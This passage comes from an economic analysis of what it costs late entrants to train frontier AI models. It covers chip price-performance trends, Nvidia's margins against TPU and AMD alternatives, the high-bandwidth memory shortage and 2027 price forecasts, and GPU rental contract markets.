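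Late entrants would not get the savings from a new numeric format immediately. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* reports that the early adopters were mostly developers of relatively large models. A newcomer who waits for others to work out a reliable method could be several years behind them.

### Converting a higher bill into years

With an annual rate of improvement in place of a doubling time, the formula for an obstacle's delay becomes:

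delay = ln(cost multiplier) / ln(1 + annual improvement)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula also gives the time a bill takes to fall by a certain factor.

| Cost multiplier, or fall in cost | Years at 37% | Years at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 11.5 |

At these rates, the cost of a 10^27 FLOP training run would fall tenfold, from $1.9 billion to $190 million, in about six to seven years. Epoch's confidence interval for the purchase trend gives a wider range of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

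When several obstacles apply at once, their cost multipliers are multiplied together and their delays add up. Two obstacles that each double the bill quadruple it together, and with hardware improving at 37% a year, they delay a late entrant by 4.4 years. Savings have the reverse effect, so a 1.6-fold speedup from a narrower format is worth 1.5 years of hardware progress at 37% a year, or 1.2 years at 49%.

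The formula assumes that an obstacle raises the bill by a constant factor while chips keep improving at the usual pace. An obstacle that slows the improvement has an effect that grows each year. If performance per dollar grew only 20% a year, offsetting a doubled bill would take 3.8 years instead of 2.2. The rates also describe long-term trends in purchase prices. Rental prices can depart from those trends for a year or more, as they did when they rose in 2026.

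### Can the trend last?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* attributes recent progress mainly to better chip designs, denser transistors and narrower number formats. Number formats have little or no room left to narrow, because common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Developers who still train in 16 bits can save money by switching to a narrower format, but they can do that only once or twice.

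Some design improvements were also one-time gains. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. On its V100 chip, they performed 16-bit operations about four times as fast as the ordinary circuits. Epoch AI found that operations per second had grown only about 20% a year, excluding the gains from tensor cores and narrower number formats. If performance per dollar slowed to that rate, a tenfold fall in cost would take 12.6 years. This is a pessimistic case, since designers may well find other improvements.

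In its 2022 study, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the price-performance of ordinary processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or about 35% a year. Progress was slower between 2008 and 2018, when the doubling time was three to four years, according to a 2020 report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She expected the doubling time to be about 2.5 years around 2025. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch AI gives the same doubling time for the period since the early 2010s and says Blackwell continues the pattern.

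Explicit forecasts of performance per dollar are scarcer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, also from November 2026, says that growth in training compute, training costs and data centers appears set to continue through 2030. This is only indirect evidence about performance per dollar, since companies could sustain that growth for a while by spending more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once described GPU progress as 25-fold every five years, or about 90% a year, but the 2022 study found that this greatly overstated the long-term trend. Over a decade or more, 37% a year is a safer assumption than 49%, and even 37% requires new gains to replace those from narrower formats.

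Larger chips will not necessarily bring further gains per dollar. The GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but each GPU contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's single piece and only about a quarter faster. By Epoch's figures, the GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Most of the improvement per dollar came from Nvidia selling two pieces of silicon for much less than the price of two H100s. How far that can continue depends on what a chip costs to make and how much Nvidia charges above that.

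## Vendor margins and competition among chip designers

Nvidia's customers pay about four times what its products cost to make. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. A late entrant that buys or rents Nvidia's chips pays that margin. Google and Amazon avoid it when they use their own chip designs.

### What the price is made of

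Nvidia pays TSMC to make its processors and mount them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This memory accounted for about two-thirds of component costs by late 2025. Nvidia's production costs include the profit margins of TSMC and the memory makers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. The quarterly figures in Epoch's study of chip purchases add up to about $196 billion for 2025, so components cost about 27 cents for every dollar that buyers spent.

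The two totals don't cover quite the same chips. The $196 billion includes chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon, but the $52 billion excludes their components, which understates the component share. Epoch AI also counts components in unfinished and unsold chips, which overstates the share. Google's and Amazon's chips raise it too, because Epoch's prices for them include no designer's margin.

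Still, 27 cents is close to Nvidia's overall cost of about 29 cents per dollar of sales. That figure comes from its adjusted gross margin of 71.3% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and it covers everything Nvidia sells, including networking equipment and gaming cards.

Nvidia spends little of its gross margin on developing new chips. In the October quarter, its operating expenses, which include research, were 8 cents per dollar of revenue, and its operating profit was 67 cents. At the same sales volume, it could cut its prices by almost two-thirds before losing money.

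### What halving the margin would save

If Nvidia's company-wide margin of 74.8% applies to the H100, a chip sold at Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000 costs about $6,600 to make and brings in about $19,400 above that. If competition halved the $19,400, the price would fall to about $16,300, whereas halving the percentage margin to 37.4% would lower it to about $10,500.

The cost of a training run would fall much less than the price of the chip, because the chip accounts for only $26,000 of the roughly $71,000 it costs to own an H100 over its working life. The table is based on the assumption that rents fall in line with the owner's costs.

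| Nvidia's margin on an H100 | Chip price | Bill for 10^25 FLOP | Hardware progress worth as much, at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19,400 (74.8% of the price) | $26,000 | $19 million | – |
| $9,700 (half the dollars) | $16,300 | $16.4 million | 0.5 years |
| $3,900 (half the percentage) | $10,500 | $14.8 million | 0.8 years |
| None | $6,600 | $13.8 million | 1.0 years |

Nvidia also earns a margin on networking and other parts of a cluster, so the table probably understates the effect. If Nvidia earned a 74.8% margin on all of the $52,000 in cluster hardware per H100, halving its margin dollars would equal a full year of progress instead of six months. Either way, the saving is one-time, because once the margin is gone, the bill falls only as fast as the cost of making and running the hardware.

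### Chips at cost

In the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times, and Nvidia's newer GB300 offered 2.3 times. Over the whole year, the two in-house chips from Google and Amazon accounted for 7% of the spending in Epoch's data and 18% of the performance.

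This comparison sets one company's costs against another's selling prices. Applying Nvidia's latest company-wide margin to every chip allows a rough like-for-like comparison.

| Chip | Performance per dollar as Epoch prices it (H100 = 1) | With every chip at cost | With every chip at a 74.8% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
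| H100 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The GB300 beats both in-house chips when all three are compared at cost. Without the extra credit it gets for 4-bit arithmetic, it would score about 6.2 and only just lead the TPU v6e. The in-house chips therefore look cheap mainly because their owners don't pay a designer's margin, rather than because they cost less to make per operation. The GB300 is also slightly newer, and the margin on any one Nvidia product may differ from the company's average.

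Google gets 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 buyer, which is equivalent to about three years of progress in chips, although it also has to pay its own design staff. Outside customers get whatever part of that advantage Google chooses to pass on.

### Is competition lowering prices?

Nvidia's accounts do not yet show competition reducing its margins. In the year to October 2026, its revenue doubled and its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. The company expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but rising costs explain that fall better than cheaper rivals do. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that higher costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

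In August, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reported that some large customers had been told that many servers with Nvidia's chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of soaring memory prices. The increases cover Grace Blackwell systems and their successor, Vera Rubin. The report relied on people familiar with the process, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

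Servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning an AI data center, so a 15% increase in server prices would add about 9% to the total. If owners passed that on in full, a $19 million training run would cost $20.7 million. About three months of hardware progress would offset the increase. Some of the increase may come sooner, since Liu found in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that higher server prices had already led many cloud providers to charge AI developers more.

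A high margin can magnify cost increases like these. To keep a 75% margin, Nvidia has to raise a chip's price by $400 for every $100 increase in component costs. If it raises the price by only $100, its percentage margin falls but it earns as much per chip as before. The forecast margin of 71–72% suggests that Nvidia is absorbing part of the increase for now.

The newest hardware also costs far more per unit. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on a GPU rental company's site, cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, compared with $3.99 million for a GB300 rack. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a Vera Rubin GPU must do almost twice as much training work to match the older one's performance per dollar. The GPUs' share of the rack's cost has fallen from 63% to 51%, so a price war over GPUs alone would save buyers a smaller share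 of the total than before.

#### Google

Google is the competitor most likely to change this, because it has begun selling TPUs as well as renting them out. It made its first deliveries to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the company expects more of the revenue in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that these sales carry a gross margin of 30%. At that margin, the TPU v6e would score about 4.1, still 1.8 times the GB300's score. However, buyers in 2027 will get newer TPUs in complete systems, so the actual advantage could be quite different.

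Forecasts of system prices imply a smaller gap. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. For Nvidia, Narahari cites The Information's estimate that a 17% price increase would add at least $5 billion to the hardware for a one-gigawatt data center. That implies the hardware costs at least $29 billion before the increase and $34 billion after it. TPU systems would therefore be 10–25% cheaper per gigawatt, though this comparison ignores how much training each gigawatt supports.

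Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors that it offers 2.7 times better price-performance for training. In the remarks IEEE ComSoc quotes, he didn't say what he was comparing it with. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) describes the new TPUs' improvement as a gain over earlier TPUs, so the figure may not be a comparison with Nvidia.

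Google also has little reason to start a price war while it can't make enough chips. yam News' *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026) reports that a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC cut expected 2026 TPU output from about 4 million to 3 million. Output could reach 5 or 6 million in 2027. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's own frontier AI research comes first, then products such as Search, and then cloud customers.

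#### AMD and the Chinese designers

AMD, the other large American seller of GPUs, earns much less than Nvidia on each dollar of sales. It reported a gross margin of 53% for the first quarter of 2026, although that figure includes its ordinary computer processors. If Nvidia sold the H100 at the same margin, the chip's price would be about $14,000, and the cost of a 10^25 run would fall to $15.8 million.

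AMD's discount in the rental market is smaller than that. Narahari gives median August prices of $3.00 an hour for AMD's MI300X and $3.38 for the H100, a difference of 11%. The saving disappears if a team gets 11% less training done per hour on the AMD chip.

Chinese designers probably put little pressure on Nvidia's prices. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-center processors in China in its latest forecast, so it has no large business there for them to undercut. Chips such as Huawei's matter more to buyers who can't buy from Nvidia because of export controls.

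### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

Nvidia's chips run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, and moving some programs from one to the other takes a lot of work. A team may have to rewrite the code that controls the chip directly, then check that training gives the same results and runs at a reasonable speed.

The cost of that work depends little on the size of the training run. If the move takes ten engineers six months, at the $330,000 a year that large AI companies typically pay, it costs $1.65 million. An 11% discount on computing would save about $0.2 million on a run of 10^24 FLOP, $2.1 million at 10^25 and $210 million at 10^27. Switching for a single run would therefore lose money at 10^24, the lowest proposed ceiling, roughly break even at 10^25, and save far more than it cost at 10^27. A team that planned several runs, or had little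 old code to convert, could justify switching for smaller runs.

The largest developers are already moving to AMD hardware. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), OpenAI expected to start using AMD's Helios racks in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Meta was testing its workloads on them. OpenAI is adapting its models with ROCm and Triton, its own framework for programming GPUs. If more of this work becomes public, developers that switch later will have less to do themselves. Until then, the companies with the biggest computing budgets can most easily avoid paying Nvidia's margin.

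### What a late entrant can buy

Nvidia's hardware remains the easiest to get. Its sales to buyers other than the giant cloud companies nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the October quarter. Its Vera Rubin systems were shipping to CoreWeave, Nebius and three larger clouds, so most newcomers will probably rent them before they can buy any.

| Chips | To buy | To rent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, but many servers will cost over 15% more in 2027 | Widely available |
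| AMD | Yes, including cards that fit existing data centers | Yes, but often out of stock |
| Google TPU | Complete systems, in limited supply | Google's cloud; Oracle's from 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium | Mainly for Amazon's own data centers | Amazon's cloud |

AMD is the most practical alternative for a state or company that wants to own its hardware. Its MI350 cards suit existing data centers, so the buyer needn't install a new rack. AMD's chips are harder to rent. Narahari cites a survey in which only 5–28% of MI300X listings had confirmed stock, compared with 43–51% for the H100. Oracle planned to start installing 50,000 of AMD's newer MI450 chips in the third quarter of 2026, which should make AMD's chips easier to rent.

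Google's known buyers of complete TPU systems are very large, and include Anthropic and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, Meta. Google has not said whether any government has bought one. For a run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, a late entrant would more likely rent TPUs from Google or Oracle. Hale (2026) reports in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* that Oracle will be the first rival cloud to offer them. The rent will include Google's margin, plus Oracle's if the customer rents from Oracle, so renters will not get the 5.9-fold performance per dollar that Google gets from its own chips.

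## High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Competition among chip designers can't lower its price, because they all buy it from the same three companies: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The price will roughly double in 2027. If Nvidia passes the increase on at cost, training on its newest chips will cost about 3% more, or about 12% more if it adds its usual margin. A state or firm that designs its own chips and has no supply contract may not get any HBM at all.

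### What the memory does during training

A processor can hold only a small amount of data, so it keeps the rest in HBM. At each step of training, it reads some of the model's weights and some of the training data from HBM, multiplies them, and writes the results back. It later rereads many of these results to calculate how to adjust each weight, then updates the weights in HBM.

A common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per weight. Two bytes hold the weight, two hold its latest adjustment, and twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past adjustments. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1.12 trillion bytes, which would fill the memory of fourteen H100s before the developer stored any intermediate results.

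The speed of the memory matters as well as its size. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second and moves up to 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second to or from HBM, or about 295 operations per byte. If a calculation involves fewer operations per byte than that, the processor sits idle while it waits for data. When the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

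time = max(FLOP / peak FLOP/s, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying a grid of *n* × *n* weights by the numbers that represent *b* tokens. This takes 2*n*²*b* operations. In 16-bit arithmetic each number occupies two bytes, so reading the weights and inputs and writing the outputs moves 2*n*² + 4*nb* bytes. The ratio is

operations per byte = nb / (n + 2b)

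When *b* is much smaller than *n*, this is roughly *b*. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch, so it does more work per byte when the batch is larger. For a grid of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, the results are as follows.

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of an H100's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 11% |
| 320 | 297 | 100% |
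| 4,096 | 2,048 | 100% |

During training, the text already exists, so the chip can usually process thousands of tokens together. A finished model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Companies compensate by serving many users at once, but the chip must still read the stored data for each user's conversation separately. Serving models therefore depends much more on memory speed than training them does, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) cites the growth of serving as one reason HBM has become scarce.

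Memory bandwidth does limit some parts of training. Updating the weights, for example, takes only a few operations for each number the chip reads. Reinforcement learning is limited more, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time. Models like DeepSeek-V3 also need larger batches, because they send each token through only a few of many groups of weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 groups in most layers, so it takes a batch of more than 10,000 tokens to give a typical group enough work to keep the chip busy. A large training run can supply that many.

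### The memory wall

Engineers call the widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the memory wall. Nvidia's specifications show how far it has grown since 2016.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per second | Bytes per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 7.3 × 10^11 | 29 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^11 | 139 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 295 |
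| GB300 | 2025 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 8.0 × 10^12 | 310 |

Arithmetic became about 120 times as fast over this period, and memory only eleven times as fast. The gap widened most in 2017, when tensor cores sped up arithmetic far more than Nvidia could speed up memory. Since the H100, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed has hardly changed, because Nvidia has fitted each chip with more and faster HBM. According to Epoch AI, the B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200, which is an H100 with extra memory. Nvidia has therefore had to spend more of each chip's budget on memory to keep the gap from growing.

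Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of the four big US designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If the error is only in the memory cost estimate, the plausible ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which don't overlap. If the cost estimates for the other components are also wrong, in the opposite direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. A rise is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

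Components cost 27 cents per dollar of chip spending, and HBM makes up 63% of that, or about 17 cents. The designer's margin is much larger, so if memory prices doubled, the price of a chip would rise by a much smaller percentage.

### Why so few companies make it

To make a stack, a manufacturer produces thin memory chips, runs thousands of vertical connections through each one, and bonds them in layers on top of a base chip that controls the flow of data. The current generation, HBM4, has 12 to 16 layers. A fault in one layer can ruin the stack. Even if each layer were bonded correctly 99% of the time, 11% of 12-layer stacks and 15% of 16-layer stacks would fail.

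Taller stacks are also harder to cool. 권's *"2040년 HBM 36단·낸드 2000단"* (2026) reports that engineers expect to replace the tiny metal bumps between layers with direct copper joints, which would fit more layers into the same height. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as the previous generation, HBM3E, so it needs larger chips. In *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), the market research firm TrendForce expected these changes to add more than 30% to the price even before the shortage.

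HBM uses three to four times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. The same three companies dominate DRAM, so each wafer they use for HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory by more than it adds to the supply of HBM. CNAS reports that improvements in memory density have stalled over the past decade, so the companies can't easily make up the difference with denser chips.

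In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the HBM in the world, after US export controls closed the Chinese market to the main suppliers. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of demand in 2027 and Google for 31% (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*), which leaves about a quarter for all other buyers.

### Prices in 2027

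Each HBM4 stack in Nvidia's Rubin chips holds 36 gigabytes, or 288 gigabits. Hart's *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (2026) cites a Korea Economic Daily report that the price of a stack could rise from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027, based on a forecast increase of 121%. But 박's *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (2026) shows that TrendForce's 121% forecast is for the average price per gigabit across all generations of HBM. Part of that rise comes from customers switching to HBM4, which costs more.

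TrendForce has since given separate figures for HBM4. 장's *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'* (2026), a report from TrendForce's November event in Seoul, puts the price at at least $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and $3 to $5.50 in 2027. At those prices, a 36-gigabyte stack would rise from about $590 to between $860 and $1,580. The $1,300 figure is near the middle of that range.

Unofficial prices reported from the negotiations also fit the range, though the reports disagree on who pays what. In August the investment bank Cantor heard from industry sources that SK hynix would charge Nvidia $4 per gigabit, Broadcom $4.50 and AMD $5, according to 박's *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (2026). 권's *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (2026) reports that in October a Korean analyst put Samsung's price at around $4 to the high $4s, but some of SK hynix's HBM4 in the low $3s.

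The price of older memory will rise less. The same report gives a 2027 forecast of $2.30 to $2.50 per gigabit for HBM3E, which Blackwell chips use. TrendForce's averages imply that it cost roughly $1.50 in 2026, so the memory on a B300 would cost about $2,100 more in 2027.

HBM prices are jumping in 2027 because HBM contracts lagged behind the rest of the market. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, but HBM makers set their prices once a year, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). By mid-2026, HBM sold for about as much as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). At equal prices per gigabyte, a manufacturer earns only a third or a quarter as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so manufacturers had a strong reason to demand higher HBM prices.

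### What this adds to a training run

A Rubin chip has eight stacks, so a $700 increase per stack adds $5,600 to the cost of making it. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs costs $7.8 million, which implies about $55,000 for each GPU and $108,000 for its share of the rack. If servers are 60% of the cost of owning a data center, the full cost per GPU is about $181,000. The extra $5,600 then adds 10% to the price of the chip, 5% to the rack and 3% to the cost of a training run. Hardware progress at 37% a year would offset that 3% in about five weeks.

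Nvidia may raise its prices by more than the extra cost of HBM. To keep its margin at 75%, it would have to raise the chip's price by $22,400, which would add 12% to the bill. Its reported price increase of over 15% on servers from early 2027 comes to about $16,000 per GPU, nearly three times the extra cost of HBM. Some of the difference could be margin, but ordinary memory has also become expensive. A Vera Rubin rack holds 54 terabytes of it for the processors that manage the GPUs. At $10 a gigabyte, roughly the open-market price that the research firm SemiAnalysis expected in spring 2026, that would cost $540,000, or $7,500 per GPU.

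SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 to rise by as much as 20% by the end of 2026, mostly because of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). If servers are 60% of the total cost, a 20% rise would add 12% to that total, the same as the Rubin estimate with a full margin. The delay is about four and a half months.

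The largest estimates come from big cloud companies' spending. SemiAnalysis expected memory of all kinds to take 30% of their capital spending in 2026, and DRAM prices to more than double that year. At half the new memory price, the same equipment would cost 15% less, so the increase would raise the total by about 18%, enough to offset six months of hardware progress. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts the share at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Those figures look too high for a training cluster, because HBM at $1,300 a stack and ordinary memory at $10 a gigabyte together make up only about 17% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack.

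Designers can save money by using less HBM per chip. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia has considered 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. With the same memory chips, an 8-layer stack holds 24 gigabytes instead of 36. It costs 10–20% more per gigabyte, because the cost of the base chip is spread over fewer gigabytes, but the whole stack would cost about $950 to $1,040 instead of $1,300.

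Saving money by using 8-layer memory stacks instead of 12-layer ones would do little harm to training. The shorter stacks can have as many data connections, so they needn't be slower. Holding a model with 70 billion weights would take at least six chips instead of four, but any serious training run uses hundreds. Companies that serve models would lose more, because they need the memory for their users' conversations.

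### Buying without a contract

Late entrants that rent or buy finished chips don't have to find HBM, but they pay whatever memory costs the chip designer passes on. Nvidia gets better terms than its rivals. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia pays well below the market rate for DRAM, while AMD gets no such discount and generally puts more memory on each chip. If Cantor's figures are right, AMD also pays 25% more than Nvidia for HBM4.

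A state or firm that designs its own chips has to deal with the memory makers directly. There is no published price for a buyer without a contract, so the last row of the table uses an assumed price of four times $1,300. All rows use the cost of a Rubin system and compare it with a stack at $600.

| HBM4 buyer | Price per stack | Extra cost per chip | Rise in the bill | Delay at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
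| Nvidia, on Cantor's figures | $1,150 | $4,400 | 2% | 1 month |
| AMD, on Cantor's figures | $1,440 | $6,700 | 4% | 1.4 months |
| No contract, at four times $1,300 | $5,200 | $36,800 | 20% | 7 months |

Even at that price, anyone who can afford to design an AI chip can bear the extra cost, but getting the memory is harder. 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and still gets requests for more. Samsung has signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten others, and aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under contract.

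SK hynix has contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, counting demand still under negotiation. Customers have to pay deposits, which a well-funded government could afford but a small firm might not. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers reached $390 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of multi-year memory purchases.

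A newcomer to chip design that can't get HBM until 2029 or 2030 loses several years, however much money it has. For newcomers, this delay is a far bigger obstacle than the price of HBM.

### When the shortage may end

The most optimistic forecast is from Counterpoint, another research firm, which expects memory prices to stop rising around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would stay high. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise more slowly in the first half of 2027 and to be flat or slightly up in the second half.

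Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028, because factories started in 2027 will take too long to build and equip. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. According to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), SK hynix argues that adding factories doesn't increase supply proportionally, since newer memory takes more resources to make. Both companies have an incentive to make customers worry about supply, because that encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

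Independent analysts don't expect HBM prices to fall soon either. 황's *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수"* (2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Omdia predicted that market conditions would change in 2028–2029, as new factories open, and that HBM prices would fall in 2030. TrendForce says 2028 is hard to predict. Samsung plans to add 400,000 wafers a month at one site, SK hynix is aiming for 300,000 at another, and the Chinese firm CXMT wants to add 100,000 to 200,000 after 2028. On the demand side, the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections could delay data centers planned for 2028 and later.

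The industry's history suggests that prices could eventually fall a long way. High prices encourage every manufacturer to build factories, which open years later at about the same time and create a glut. According to CNAS, repeated cycles of this kind bankrupted one company after another and reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. The survivors became cautious and cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory, which helped cause the present shortage.

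Some of today's demand may also be illusory. SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers placed duplicate orders to secure enough supply, and manufacturers that expanded to fill those orders ended up with too much capacity. Deposits discourage duplicate orders this time, but they cover only signed contracts.

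The manufacturers are trying to avoid another glut. SK hynix plans to construct its new factory buildings early but equip them in stages, as demand requires. TechInsights expects long-term contracts to reduce the usual price swings. If prices still collapse, customers with contracts may have to keep paying more than the market price, because SK hynix's contracts let prices move only within an agreed range. A late entrant without a contract could then buy memory for less than the companies that had shut it out of the market.

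## Renting compute at home and abroad

Most late entrants will rent their chips, so their price per operation depends on the rental market as well as the hardware. Newer chips do far more work per dollar than the H100, yet the typical one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.40 in April 2026. Renting is still the quickest way to start training, and the chips can be in another country. But since November 2026, US rules have limited how much computing Chinese companies can rent abroad, and the US government could extend the limits to others.

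### Who gets which contract

Two kinds of company rent out GPUs: giant cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides their contracts by length.

| Length | Main customers | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months, including hourly rental | Anyone with a short job | Posted price, little or no commitment |
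| Three months to three years | Ordinary companies, AI startups, smaller laboratories | Negotiated price, typically 25% paid in advance |
| Four to five years | Leading AI companies | Clusters of 50 megawatts or more, often built to the customer's design |

Hourly rental is either on-demand or spot. An on-demand customer keeps the chips for as long as it pays. A spot customer pays roughly half as much, but the provider can take the chips back at any time. Spot rental suits a job that saves its progress often and can restart, which is harder to arrange when hundreds of chips are working on one model.

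Providers prefer long contracts. A five-year commitment from a creditworthy customer lets a neocloud borrow cheaply to build the cluster, and one such deal replaces dozens of small ones. If an AI company's credit isn't good enough, a giant cloud company sometimes signs the contract instead and resells the computing to the AI company for a share of the revenue.

The ceiling largely determines which of these contracts a late entrant needs. A 100-day run takes about 290 H100s at 10^24 FLOP and 2,900 at 10^25, and a developer can look for either amount among the contracts of up to three years. At 10^26, the run takes 29,000 H100s or about 11,500 GB300s. That is about half of a small long-term deal, since SemiAnalysis puts a 50-megawatt deal at about 24,000 GB300s. A run at 10^27 would need about 115,000 GB300s, more than two 100-megawatt deals would provide.

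A five-year contract costs much more than the training run. The 11,500 GB300s would use about 24 megawatts. At the five-year prices given earlier ($9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year), the contract would cost between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion in total. The 10^26 run costs about $170 million at April's H100 rent of $2.40 an hour. To justify the contract, a newcomer would need years of other work for the cluster, or customers to sublet it to.

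### Posted prices and negotiated ones

Most rental business is on contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. Published price lists mainly cover short rentals. Providers tend to leave these listed prices unchanged for months while utilization rises and falls, and change them only when too many chips are idle or none are left. Listed prices therefore often lag behind contract prices.

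A listed chip may also be unavailable to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings were marked as available in early November. Many of the others gave no stock status, so some of those chips may have been available too. On-demand listings for the H200 ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft. Prices differ partly because they cover different amounts of networking, storage and other server hardware.

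The same index allows a rough comparison between renting by the hour and reserving chips for a fixed term. Reserving is cheaper only if the customer uses the chips for more than a certain share of the term:

break-even share = reserved price / on-demand price

| Chip | On-demand median | Reserved median | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $3.26 | 83% |
| B300 | $9.32 | $5.02 | 54% |

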